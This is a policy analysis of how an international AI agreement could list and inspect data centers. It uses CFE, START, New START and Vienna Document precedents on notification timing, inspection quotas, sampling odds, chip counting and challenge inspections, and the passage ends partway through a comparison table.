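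Reporting nearly every change, as New START requires, would produce too many messages. The 100-megawatt site has about 640 racks and adds 64 in the first month, or roughly two a day. A percentage threshold avoids this, but it allows a large site to add a lot of hardware without notice. Ten percent of the chips at a one-gigawatt campus is 46,000 Blackwells, and at a five-gigawatt campus it would be 230,000. Negotiators could require a notice at 10 percent or 100,000 H100-equivalents, whichever is smaller. The state would then report each time it added 40,000 Blackwells to the five-gigawatt campus.

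### Construction speeds in 2025 and 2026

Ten percent a month is a realistic rate for a site that a company is building in a hurry. xAI took 122 days to install the first 100,000 AI chips at its Colossus site, a former appliance factory in Memphis. It doubled that number in another 92 days, by early 2025, which is growth of about 26 percent a month. With a yearly exchange of lists, the whole 214-day project could have started after one list and reached 200,000 chips before the next.

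xAI bought a warehouse for a second Memphis site in March 2025. Outside analysts estimated that it had about 200 megawatts of cooling by August and 350 by January 2026, an increase of roughly 12 percent a month. Musk announced that January that the site was the first gigawatt training cluster. The difference shows why an entry needs an exact definition of power. A company can truthfully give the size of its planned grid connection, its installed cooling or the chips it has switched on, and the three can differ by hundreds of megawatts.

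The OpenAI campus in Abilene grew in larger steps. Builders broke ground in June 2024, the first two of eight buildings were running by September 2025, and the other six were planned for mid-2026. At an average of 150 megawatts per building, a December 2025 list would have shown 300 megawatts. If the builders kept to the plan, the campus would have reached four times that capacity almost half a year before the next yearly list.

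For data centers, the CFE Treaty's 42 days' notice is more useful than the 48 hours' notice New START required before a missile left its factory. Even xAI's first site took long enough to build that the company could have given 42 days' notice before switching on the power. New START's notice gave the other side a chance to watch the missile come out by satellite, but satellites would show very little of a chip shipment.

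A workable schedule would therefore keep the notice at the start of construction and move the power notice to 42 days before each hall is switched on. It would add a notice within five days of each large increase in chips and a full list every six months. The construction rule would also have to cover companies that convert an existing building, as xAI did. An AI agreement would not need START's provision that let a state suspend notices while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis, then send the delayed notices afterward. Data centers can't be moved to safety as missile launchers can, and a rival would most want to know about sudden growth during a crisis.

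### The European Union's list

The European Union's energy reporting rules already produce a list of individual data centers. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators that meet the 500-kilowatt threshold to report to a European database. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024, and since 2025 they have been due by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year.

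Each report names the data center, its owner and its operator, and gives the month the center opened. The report also covers installed power, floor area, yearly electricity and water use, waste heat, renewable energy, storage capacity and data traffic. The location is a code for the municipality, so an analyst who has only this field might have to choose among dozens of buildings. On a shared campus, each data center's operator reports separately.

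There is no field for AI chips. Operators must report server capacity using a benchmark built around ordinary processors. The Uptime Institute (2025), a data center research and certification firm, asked the Commission to accept separate measures for GPU servers. Many data centers rent space to companies that bring their own machines, and the institute called it unworkable to require these landlords to collect figures from every tenant. A treaty that relied on landlords for chip counts would have the same problem, unless governments could also demand the figures from tenants.

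The yearly cycle obscures fast growth even more than the CFE cycle does. If a site's installed power changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. The site that grew from 100 to 314 megawatts would report about 187, but by the May deadline it would have reached about 480 if it kept growing at the same rate.

Only about 770 facilities, or roughly 36 percent of those eligible, took part in the first round, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The total of just over 2,000 eligible sites was an estimate, so the Commission did not know exactly who was missing. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reported that many operators lacked sufficient or accurate data. Operators had these gaps even though they had little reason to hide their sites from a foreign enemy,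 so the first lists under a data center treaty would probably contain many honest mistakes.

The CFE Treaty gave states 90 days to correct the data they handed over at signing. New START used one symbol for data that did not apply to a state and another for data that existed but would be provided later. A data center agreement would benefit from both rules, since a rival could otherwise mistake a blank field for concealment.

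The Commission and national governments must keep the figures for single sites confidential. The public sees totals and averages for each country and for the Union. Averages by type or size are published only where a group has at least three data centers. The top size group starts at 10 megawatts, so a modest commercial site and a gigawatt campus would fall in the same group.

This confidentiality did not hold everywhere. The Uptime Institute found that the Netherlands had passed a law requiring publication and had posted all its 2024 reporting forms, and operators feared that other countries would do the same. Parties to a data center treaty would therefore have to ensure that its secrecy rules overrode their own disclosure laws. The Commission has kept developing the scheme, and on 2 July 2026 it published a revised draft for a mandatory sustainability rating and electronic label, according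 to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*.

### Is a list of sites a list of targets?

A government could refuse to exchange lists because doing so would tell an enemy where to strike. Data centers are already military targets. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may become increasingly attractive targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

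Giving a rival the coordinates of the Abilene campus would add nothing to what its military could find in an afternoon. Companies announce the largest AI campuses, local authorities hold hearings about them, and anyone can buy satellite images of the construction. Amazon's data centers are less public, because the company keeps their exact addresses out of its marketing, but builders, suppliers, local officials and many neighbors know where they are. The attackers in the Gulf did not need a treaty list to find their targets.

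The objection is stronger for smaller sites. A 9-megawatt data center, about the size of one at the 10,000 H100-equivalent threshold, can look like an ordinary warehouse. A major power could probably find it anyway, but an armed group or a state without good satellites might not, and a leaked list would reveal its location to them. Every additional party makes a leak more likely, so a list that only the United States and China exchange is safer than one that goes to 30 governments.

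Coordinates may also be the least dangerous part of an entry. An attacker would learn from the chip counts which campus to hit first, and could learn from a detailed diagram which transformers to destroy to cut its power for months. START allowed states to omit the buildings where they stored warheads from certain diagrams of bases for missiles on trains. A data center diagram could likewise show the boundary and the halls without labeling the electrical equipment.

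The United States and Russia accepted the risk for their nuclear missiles, which were far more obvious targets. But silos are hardened against attack, and New START let mobile launchers leave their bases without reporting where they went, because missiles that could hide were harder to destroy in a first strike. Data centers have neither protection, and coarser coordinates would not protect them. START generally gave locations to the nearest minute, or within about a kilometer from north to south, and an attacker who got that close to a gigawatt campus would almost certainly find it. The case for listing large campuses therefore depends on their being impossible to hide anyway, and it weakens as the size threshold for listing falls.

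## How are listed sites inspected?

A government can check many entries on a list by satellite, but it has to send inspectors to count what is indoors. The CFE Treaty, New START and the Vienna Document all provided for such visits. Their rules had to let inspectors reach a site before the host could rearrange it, while keeping them from learning much beyond what the list covered.

### A CFE inspection, hour by hour

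Suppose a government wants to check the invented garrison at Lipova, which reported 90 tanks in its tank regiment. Under the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, the visit could go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The inspecting state gives notice, which the host must acknowledge within three hours |
| Tuesday, 20:00 | Nine inspectors land at the point of entry, and escorts examine their equipment |
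| Wednesday, 06:00 | The inspectors name Lipova as the site |
| Wednesday, 13:00 | They reach the garrison and receive the site diagram |
| Wednesday, 13:30 | They choose the tank regiment as the object to inspect |
| Wednesday, 14:30 | The host's briefing ends and the count begins |
| Thursday, 13:00 | Both sides sign the report |
| Thursday, 20:00 | The inspectors are back at the point of entry |

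The inspecting state must give at least 36 hours' notice before its team arrives. The notice tells the host who is coming, where they will arrive and when they will name the site. They must name it between 1 and 16 hours after arrival. The host can narrow down the possible sites, because the annual list gives a point of entry for each one. After the inspectors name the site, the host may take up to six hours to prepare it, and must get them there within nine hours, or 15 in difficult terrain. The host therefore knows at least a day and a half ahead that inspectors are coming, but usually has no more than nine hours to change anything at the site they choose.

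The briefing must explain any difference between the list and what is at the site. The host says where any missing tanks are, and where any extra tanks came from, when they arrived and how long they will stay. Suppose the regiment has only 70 of its 90 tanks and the host says that the other 20 are at a repair depot. Because more than 15 percent are missing, the inspectors may go to the depot next to check whether the tanks are there.

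The team can split into three groups and bring cameras, binoculars, tape measures and laptops. It can also ask for a helicopter flight over a large site. Inspectors may go almost anywhere on the site except areas that belong only to a regiment they did not choose to inspect. They may examine weapons only closely enough to confirm their number and type.

Inspectors can spend up to 48 hours at one site. A team visiting only one site gets less, because its total time in the country is also limited to 48 hours, including the wait at the point of entry and most of the travel. Each further inspection adds 36 hours to this limit, up to ten days in total, so one team could carry out six inspections in a trip. If the escorts can't clear up a question on the spot, the inspectors record it in the signed report, with photographs if they help.

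Under the CFE Treaty, the host may not refuse inspectors access to a listed site. It can delay them only for reasons beyond its control, or because too many teams are already there. But it can strike anyone from the other side's list of up to 400 inspectors, and the other side cannot object. New START allowed this only on specific grounds, such as a criminal charge. For data centers, a host would probably want the CFE rule, since some of the best-qualified inspectors would be engineers who had worked for its companies' competitors.

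### New START inspections and Vienna Document visits

New START divided its inspections into two types, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*. Each side could carry out ten Type One inspections a year at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers. Inspectors checked how many weapons were there, then chose one missile and counted the warheads on it. Each side could also carry out eight Type Two inspections a year, mostly at places that held weapons not in active service, such as storage and repair sites. Type Two inspections also covered former sites, to confirm that the other side had not resumed using them.

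| Rule | CFE Treaty | New START | Vienna Document evaluation visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 36 hours | 32 hours | 5 days |
| When the host learns the site | 1 to 16 hours after arrival | Within 4 hours of arrival | In the request |
| Longest time from naming the site to reaching it | Usually 9 hours | 24 hours | Not applicable |
| Time on site | Up to 48 hours | 24 hours for most Type Two inspections | Up to 12 hours |
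| Yearly number a state must accept | 15 percent of its objects | 18 | One for every 60 units, up to 15 |

New START gave the host more time to bring inspectors to the site, but within an hour of the inspectors naming a base, the host had to stop removing missiles or bombers from it, along with any container or vehicle large enough to hide one. If fewer than half of a base's deployed land-based missiles were present, the inspectors could choose another site, or go home without using up one of their ten inspections. The threshold was 30 percent for submarine missiles and 70 percent for bombers.

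Vienna Document visits are less intrusive. The visiting state names the unit in advance, and the host can decline, with reasons, if the unit is unavailable. States with combat aircraft must also invite all the other participating states to an air base, but only once every five years, and the host picks the base. These visits help officers get to know each other's forces, but they would rarely catch a host that wanted to hide something.

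A data center agreement would need New START's freeze, mainly to keep spare chips from being removed. Hiding a tenth of the racks at the one-gigawatt campus in nine hours would mean disconnecting and removing 640 of them, or 71 an hour, and each weighs more than a ton. But the 4,000 spare chips in the campus's storage room would fit in a few trucks. New START's guards could ignore vehicles too small to hold a missile, but guards at a data center would have to hold every van until inspectors had looked inside.

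New START also let a host temporarily exempt a site from inspection in exceptional circumstances, such as when an air base was supporting a military operation. That exemption would be dangerous in an AI agreement, because a government could claim that any data center its armed forces used was supporting a military operation.

### How many inspections must a state accept?

CFE quotas depend on how many objects of verification a state has and how long the treaty has been in force. For a state with 200 objects, the numbers are:

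| Period | Share of objects | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20 percent | 40 |
| Each of the next three years | 10 percent | 20 a year |
| Next 120 days | 20 percent | 40 |
| Every year after that | 15 percent | 30 a year |

The inspection rate was higher at the start, when governments were checking the first lists, and again after three years, when states were supposed to have scrapped their surplus weapons. Even a state with very few objects must accept one inspection a year. Challenge inspections, which cover unlisted places, count against the same total.

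No state may use more than half of another's yearly quota, which leaves at least 15 of the 30 inspections for other governments. A state also may not inspect a member of its own alliance more than five times a year. Without that limit, allies could use up each other's quotas and leave few inspections for their rivals. Neither rule would matter in an agreement between only the United States and China.

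A serious flaw in the percentage rule is that a state faces fewer inspections if it leaves objects off its list. If the state with 200 objects lists only 160, the other states may carry out 24 inspections instead of 30. New START avoided this by fixing the number of inspections at 18, whatever the length of the list. Negotiators could also set a minimum based on each side's own estimate of how many sites the other has, although they would then have to argue about those estimates.

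The number of inspections a treaty allows is partly political. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. He points out that each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

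### What can a random sample catch?

If inspectors choose sites at random, the chance that they visit at least one false entry is

P = 1 − C(N − F, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of entries on the list, F is the number of false ones and n is the number of inspections. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that every visit goes to an honest entry. With 100 sites and 15 inspections, the results are:

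| False entries | Chance of visiting at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 percent |
| 5 | 56 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent |

A state that falsifies one entry will probably go undetected that year. If the entry stays false for five years and inspectors draw a new sample each year, the chance of detection rises to 56 percent. Sampling therefore tends to catch large or lasting violations but miss small, brief ones, which was acceptable for a treaty about tanks.

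The formula assumes that inspectors recognize a false entry when they see it. If they notice only half the time, the chance of catching at least one of five false entries falls from 56 percent to about a third. But inspectors rarely choose sites at random. They can improve their odds by going where satellite images or intelligence reports disagree with the list.

### Do quotas make sense for a few dozen sites?

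Suppose a state lists 30 large AI sites. A quota of 15 percent would allow four or five inspections a year, and the chance of visiting any one false entry that year would again be about 15 percent. Missing a false entry would matter much more than it did under the CFE Treaty, because one of 30 sites could hold a tenth of the country's AI chips. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes leading AI systems as running on clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, so a few false entries could conceal a large part of a national program.

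If the quota counted one object for every 100,000 H100-equivalents, those 30 sites might contain 120 objects, and a 15 percent quota would mean 18 inspections a year. Visits would then fall mostly on the largest campuses. If inspectors chose objects at random, a campus with 12 objects would have an 87 percent chance of at least one visit a year, compared with 15 percent for a site with one object.

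Visiting every large site once a year would be simpler and would take 30 inspections, the same number that a CFE state with 200 objects must accept. But if each site received exactly one visit, its operator would not have to expect another inspection until the next year. New START let inspectors return to up to two bases in the same year for Type One inspections, and a data center agreement could likewise reserve a few repeat visits. Sampling would still be useful for smaller sites. If the list included sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, it might have hundreds of entries, too many for inspectors to visit them all.

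Sampling would also be useful inside the halls. The one-gigawatt campus has 6,400 racks, so a discrepancy in 1 percent of them would involve 64 racks, or about 4,600 Blackwell chips. That is 11,500 H100-equivalents, more than some entire listed sites would have. Inspectors would need to check about 290 racks at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 64. At five minutes per rack, three groups could finish in about eight hours. If 5 percent of the racks had discrepancies, a sample of about 60 would be enough.

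### The two-meter rule in a server hall

CFE escorts can keep inspectors out of a room if its only entrances are personnel doors no more than two meters wide. They can also refuse to open a container if any of its dimensions is less than two meters. These rules protect offices, safes and communications rooms but leave little opportunity to cheat, because a tank is more than three meters wide. New START used the same idea, with sizes based on the missiles and bombers inspectors were looking for.

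A rack of AI chips is about 60 centimeters wide, so under the CFE wording escorts could refuse to open any of the racks. They could also deny entry to most of the halls, since racks fit through ordinary double doors. Lowering the size limit would not solve this, because a Blackwell server is less than 5 centimeters high, and a limit that small would let inspectors search every cupboard on the campus.

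The power and cooling test for site diagrams would also work for deciding which rooms inspectors can enter to check for chips in use. They could enter any room with enough power and cooling to run, say, ten racks, and the host could keep ordinary offices closed. The host would have to keep spare chips in one declared storeroom, and any large stock found elsewhere on the site would be a violation.

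The CFE Treaty offers useful precedents for inspecting rooms that are too sensitive to enter. When escorts close a room or cover an object, they must say whether it contains tanks or other covered weapons. If it does, they must show or declare the weapons and satisfy the inspectors that there are no more than they said. Inspectors may look into a hardened aircraft shelter from outside, but need permission to enter. If the escorts refuse, the inspectors can ask them to bring the aircraft out. These procedures are forms of managed access, in which the host protects its secrets but still has to answer the inspectors' question.

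The treaty also has a rule for vehicles that resemble armored personnel carriers but cannot carry an infantry squad. Inspectors can have the doors opened and look inside, while the host covers any sensitive equipment. Data centers pose a similar problem, because an operator could describe racks of AI chips as ordinary servers. Inspectors would therefore need to open a sample of the racks declared to have no AI chips, as well as those declared to have them.

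### How would inspectors count chips?

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 paper by MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart, proposes that states report where their AI chips are and keep a registry up to date. Inspectors would visit the declared data centers and check that a random sample of the expected chips is there. If visits were too rare to show whether anyone had moved chips between them, inspectors would also install cameras, and the site would control who and what can leave. Scher and Thiergart consider this possible with existing technology but politically difficult, because governments would have to admit foreign inspectors.

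Inspectors could identify individual chips by reading their serial numbers, as New START inspectors read the identifiers on missiles. That treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the escort choose where inspectors stood to read them. At a data center, the operator's software can usually list the serial number of every working chip. Because the operator controls that software and could falsify its output, inspectors would have to compare the list with labels on a random sample of servers. Labels can also be false, so a technician would have to pull the hardware out of a few servers and show inspectors the chips, which would interrupt any work running on them. CFE inspectors must avoid unnecessarily disrupting the site, and a similar rule would keep this step rare.

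Inspectors could also seal racks after checking them. New START allowed an inspection team to bring 100 unique tamper-proof seals and three rolls of tamper-indicating tape. Seals would work well on spare chips in a storeroom, but less well on racks in use. According to an article in Lawfare, staff swap servers constantly, and short-term contractors often do the work. Many seals on active racks would therefore break for innocent reasons, and inspectors would have to check each break against the maintenance records.

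Cameras could monitor sites between visits. A FAR.AI talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes tamper-evident security cameras that outside parties could access. For a chip count, cameras at the loading doors might be enough, since they only need to show whether racks leave. Cameras inside the halls would show much more, including which teams work there and how often equipment fails.

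Scher and Thiergart also discuss having the chips report their location. A chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. This would make many visits unnecessary and could reveal no more than the chip's general area. But each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and a state that extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place. In 2024, they thought secure versions were at least two years away.

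| Method | What it checks | What else it may expose | How the host can limit this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting racks | Approximate number of chips | Layout and cooling design | Agree on a route through the halls |
| Reading serial numbers | Type and identity of each chip | Suppliers and delivery dates | Use numbers issued for the agreement |
| Opening sample racks | Whether the chips are real | Custom boards and cabling | Cover everything except the chips |
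| Cameras at loading doors | Whether chips leave | Delivery and repair schedules | Keep other doors out of view |

These methods require the operator to let inspectors in and accept some disruption and exposure, but inspectors do not need to see a model, its training data or its code.

### Access that reassures also exposes

Even a well-run visit can tell a rival something useful. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason why states seldom agree to limit weapons. In their model, one state can secretly build a new weapon while another tries to detect the attempt. The attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ. The other state detects it with probability τ, which rises as the first state opens itself to monitoring. Setting aside the lower value of later payoffs, cheating does not pay if

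[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the reward the cheater loses if the attempt is exposed, and G is what it gains if it gets the weapon. The left side is the expected loss, and the right side is the expected gain minus the cost. The attempt is exposed if it succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the other state detects it. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. If the weapon is worth 40, the chance of detecting a failed attempt must be at least 63 percent. That rises to 88 percent if the weapon is worth 50, so a more valuable weapon requires closer monitoring.

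A state under inspection has to worry that inspectors who come to count weapons may also learn how to attack the base. If they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspected state is unsafe. In the example, if monitoring is safe only up to a 75 percent chance of detection, the two states could make a deal over the weapon worth 40 but not over the one worth 50. Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

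Governments have resisted arms inspections that they feared would help their adversaries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections, because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore could not reassure other governments, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they might reveal weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspectors.

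The conflict is milder when the items are large, slow to build and easy to tell apart from civilian goods, and when few other secrets are nearby. It is also milder when civilian firms own the sites and the press is free. By these standards, an American commercial data center should be easier to open to inspectors than a military one in China. But AI chips are small and look the same whatever they are used for, and the hall around them may contain valuable trade secrets.

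Lamberth and Scharre cited this argument in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed it further in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses are so similar and so closely connected that no inspection can tell them apart without exposing secrets. They note that visits to nuclear power plants revealed little about a state's conventional forces, whereas checking an AI model would probably mean disclosing its algorithms and training data. They favor a cartel of leading states and companies over treaty inspections. The cartel would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on separate hardware.

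Their objection is strongest against agreements that restrict what AI systems can do or how armies use them. Inspectors who only count chips do not need to see the algorithms, so a site list avoids much of the problem, but it doesn't show how the chips are used. If governments put military AI on separate hardware, they would find it easier to open their commercial sites to inspectors.

Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a more demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance. To verify compliance, monitors might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work itself. From these, they could learn how fast a country can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security. AI makes this exposure worse because better software can draw more conclusions from the same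 records, including those a rival collected years earlier.

Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A state that worries about spying gives inspectors less access, so the other side is less certain and asks for more. Opponents of the agreement use the remaining doubt to demand still stricter checks, which makes the first state even more worried. Better monitoring technology could therefore make agreement harder. This mechanism is plausible, but no AI inspections have yet taken place that could test it. The test ban talks of 1963 show that disputes over inspections can block an agreement, but not that better detectors would have made matters worse.

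### Can inspectors learn only what they came for?

Daley's own remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the inspected state check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, so that it does not have to trust their promises. New START did some of this with simple tools. If a question arose about an object, the escort photographed it with the host's camera, from an angle both sides had agreed on. The inspectors could check that the picture was sharp, and the prints went into the report. The inspectors took no other pictures away with them.

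The treaty's radiation detectors show how two rivals can share an instrument that neither fully trusts. Inspectors used them to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was not a warhead. The detectors did this by comparing the neutron count with the background level, without producing an image of the object. Before any measurement, each side could check detectors supplied by the other for hidden functions. Inspectors could partly dismantle the host's detectors, examine them and seal the cases, and the host had the right to take apart any that the inspecting state supplied.

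AI researchers are trying to build a similar filter for computing. A working paper on MIRI's website, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes devices that could be added to existing AI hardware and would disclose only information the two sides had agreed on in advance. Confidential data would not leave the building, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that the devices were properly installed. Daley cites other work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

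A chip count needs fewer of these protections than a check on training runs, because the host's list already contains much of what a rival would learn from the count. The main additional risk is that a visit may help someone break into the site or sabotage it. IAPS warns that China and Russia may try to do both to Western AI data centers. An agreed route, covered cabling and closed electrical rooms would reduce that risk, but each restriction would also give a dishonest host more places to hide chips. If inspectors could enter electrical rooms only when the power supply did not match the chip count, the host could protect those rooms most of the time.

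Inspectors will also find honest mistakes, such as a server that a technician moved without updating the registry. A LessWrong post on the same verification system, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, warns that an agreement will quickly collapse if one side treats every technical bug as deliberate cheating. It recommends testing for common errors beforehand and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest, with more disclosure at each step. CFE inspectors have followed similar steps for decades. When tanks are missing, they hear the host's explanation, may visit the place where the tanks are supposed to be, and record anything still unexplained in a report that both sides sign.

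## What can a state do about a site that is not listed?

At a listed site, CFE inspectors can ask where missing tanks went because the host has reported how many should be there. An unlisted site has no reported count, and the ordinary right of inspection does not cover it. The treaty therefore adds challenge inspections, in which one state asks to inspect an area it chooses in another state's territory.

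### Challenge inspections in the CFE Treaty

The *Protocol on Inspection* calls the piece of territory a specified area. It can be anywhere the treaty applies, except at declared sites and places where a state is scrapping or converting weapons. It can cover at most 65 square kilometers, and no two points in it can be more than 16 kilometers apart. That allows a circle 9 kilometers across or a strip of about 15 kilometers by 4.

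In the Federation of American Scientists' copy of *Section VIII. Challenge Inspection Within Specified Areas*, the procedure starts like an ordinary inspection, except that the team gives the boundaries of an area instead of choosing a listed site. It may also name a building. The host then has two hours to agree or refuse. If it agrees, the usual limits on travel time start from that moment. The inspectors can stay for 24 hours, half the limit at a declared site. The inspectors can cancel the inspection if escorts keep them out of part of the area for more than four hours.

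A host that refuses an inspection must give "all reasonable assurance", which the protocol does not define, that the area contains no treaty-limited weapons. A refused request does not count toward the quota, and the inspectors can immediately name another area or a declared site. On the treaty's northern and southern flanks, if internal security forces have treaty-limited weapons in the area, the host must let inspectors see them even after refusing the inspection. According to the US government's legal analysis, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, the host could bring these weapons out to the inspectors but could not just show them photographs.

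In the treaty's first years, a state had to accept challenge inspections equal to up to 15 percent of its required declared-site inspections. The limit rose to 23 percent in the treaty's final, permanent phase. A state that must accept 30 inspections a year can therefore face up to six challenges, because 23 percent of 30 is 6.9, which is rounded down. Each challenge that goes ahead counts toward the 30, leaving one fewer inspection for declared sites. Every state with territory in the treaty's area must accept at least one challenge a year.

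That minimum does not fit well with the right to refuse. The US analysis treats the quota as the most that a state could be expected to accept, and says a state should agree to inspections whenever possible. A state that kept refusing could be accused of "bad faith". But the United States had no territory in the treaty's area, so it never had to accept a challenge inspection on its own soil. This makes the rule a weak guide to what it would accept in Virginia or Texas.

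Challenge inspections also covered forces that the declared-site rules left out. Naval infantry, for example, held tanks that counted toward the limits, but its units were not objects of verification, so other states could inspect them only by challenge. Finding tanks in an unlisted place did not prove a violation, since they might be in transit, on exercise or awaiting export. Finding chips in an unlisted data center would not prove one either. Under a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, an unlisted hall could legally hold 3,900 Blackwell chips but not 4,100, so inspectors would have to count them.

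A government can use challenge inspections only to test a suspicion it already has, not to search a large country. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, nearly 150,000 times the maximum inspection area, so six inspections a year would take about 25,000 years to cover it.

### Suspect sites in START, and what New START kept

START allowed "suspect-site inspections", but only at sites on an agreed list. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* says the inspections were meant to confirm that nobody was secretly assembling mobile missiles or their first stages there. Each side listed three sites. According to the Federation's lists, the American sites were in Sacramento, California, and at Magna and Hill Air Force Base in Utah. The sites in the former Soviet Union were Petropavlovsk in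 Kazakhstan, and Bershet' and Zlatoust in Russia. The parties later removed Bershet' by agreement, according to a US Department of Defense index of START documents.

The inspections counted toward a quota of 15 a year that also covered routine checks of declared data, with no more than two at any one site. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, inspectors had to give at least 16 hours' notice before landing and name the site 4 to 24 hours after their scheduled arrival.

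A similar list would be useful for AI. Anyone who wanted to run AI chips in secret would need a building with a lot of power and cooling, and ordinary data centers and cryptocurrency mines already have both. States could put such buildings on a second list if they draw, say, between 10 and 50 megawatts and supposedly hold few or no AI chips. Inspectors could then check a few each year without accusing anyone. However, the list would be much longer than START's and would still miss a hidden site built for the purpose.

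For other places, START allowed a visit only if both sides agreed to it. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, a state with an urgent concern could call a special session of the treaty's joint commission and propose a "visit with special right of access" to the site. The other side had seven days to respond. It could accept the visit, propose another way to settle the matter, or reply only with a date for the session, up to ten days later than the one requested. The session could last 30 days.

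That was slow even for missiles. An unlisted 9-megawatt data center would have only about 56 racks of Blackwell chips, which its operator could remove in much less than a week. The power and cooling equipment would take longer to remove, so inspectors who arrived late might still find it in an otherwise empty building, which would be suspicious. The seven-day deadline is reasonable for a construction site but too slow for a data center that is already running.

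New START had no suspect-site list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) explains that it put all inspectable sites under its two ordinary types of inspection. Neither side had a right to visit a place that had never been on the list. The organization still judged that the treaty preserved all the essential information. The number of Russian facilities that inspectors had to cover had fallen from about 70 to 35, and Russia had to keep its mobile missiles at listed bases. The United States also had 15 years of experience with START inspections. Negotiators of the first data center agreement would have no such history, so they would find it harder to do without a right to visit unlisted places.

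### The Vienna Document's questions and area inspections

The Vienna Document lets a state inspect an area where it believes another state is carrying out a military activity large enough to require notice. The requesting state gives its reasons, but the host cannot delay the inspection by disputing them. It can refuse only if it has already accepted three inspections that year or one from the requesting state. The area can be as large as an army-level exercise needs. In return, the host can keep inspectors out of military installations and other places that are normally restricted, so they could find a tank division in a forest but could not search a depot.

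An inspection of this kind could still help at a suspected data center. Inspectors who walked around the building could look at its transformers and cooling units up close and estimate whether it was running at 300 kilowatts or 9 megawatts. They could not tell whether the computers inside used AI chips, but they could often rule out a large site.

Under the Vienna Document, a state worried about unusual military activity away from another state's normal bases can demand an explanation before asking for any visit. The other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not settle the matter, the first state can ask for a meeting. On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used this procedure to ask Russia about its forces near the Ukrainian border and in Crimea. Russia missed the deadline, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, and Ukraine requested an emergency meeting.

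The procedure cannot force an honest answer, but it would be an easy first step for data centers. If a satellite showed a new 100-megawatt substation beside an unlisted building, a state could ask what the building was for. The other government might reply that it was an aluminum smelter, and could offer photographs of the furnaces or the name of a customer. To go undetected, a false answer would have to be consistent with whatever the asking state learned later.

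### The nuclear and chemical records

Two systems outside these five agreements show what can happen when a state does not list everything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear inspections worked. States without nuclear weapons had to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors checked the declared facilities carefully. But the system was built around those facilities, and it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite the inspections.

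After Iraq, governments strengthened the system. Under agreements called Additional Protocols, states declare more places, and the IAEA can visit suspected sites with much less political difficulty. It also receives tips from national intelligence agencies, which have the satellites and spies it lacks. Baker found no known major failure where this stronger system was in force. That is encouraging, but an undiscovered program would not appear in the record, and few states have tried to cheat under the stronger rules.

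Even before the Additional Protocols, the IAEA had the right to request special inspections, but seldom used it. In February 1993, it asked to see two undeclared sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The request did not get inspectors into the sites, but the refusal turned a technical doubt into an international crisis that was harder for other governments to ignore.

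The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives states the strongest right of challenge. A member can request an inspection of any place in another member state, and the host cannot refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop a request only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host can protect secrets through managed access, and may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. At last report, no state had requested a challenge inspection, even after Syria joined in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons.

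| Agreement | Places a state can ask to visit | Host's right to refuse | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFE Treaty | Almost any area up to 65 square kilometers | Yes, with "all reasonable assurance" | About a fifth of all inspections |
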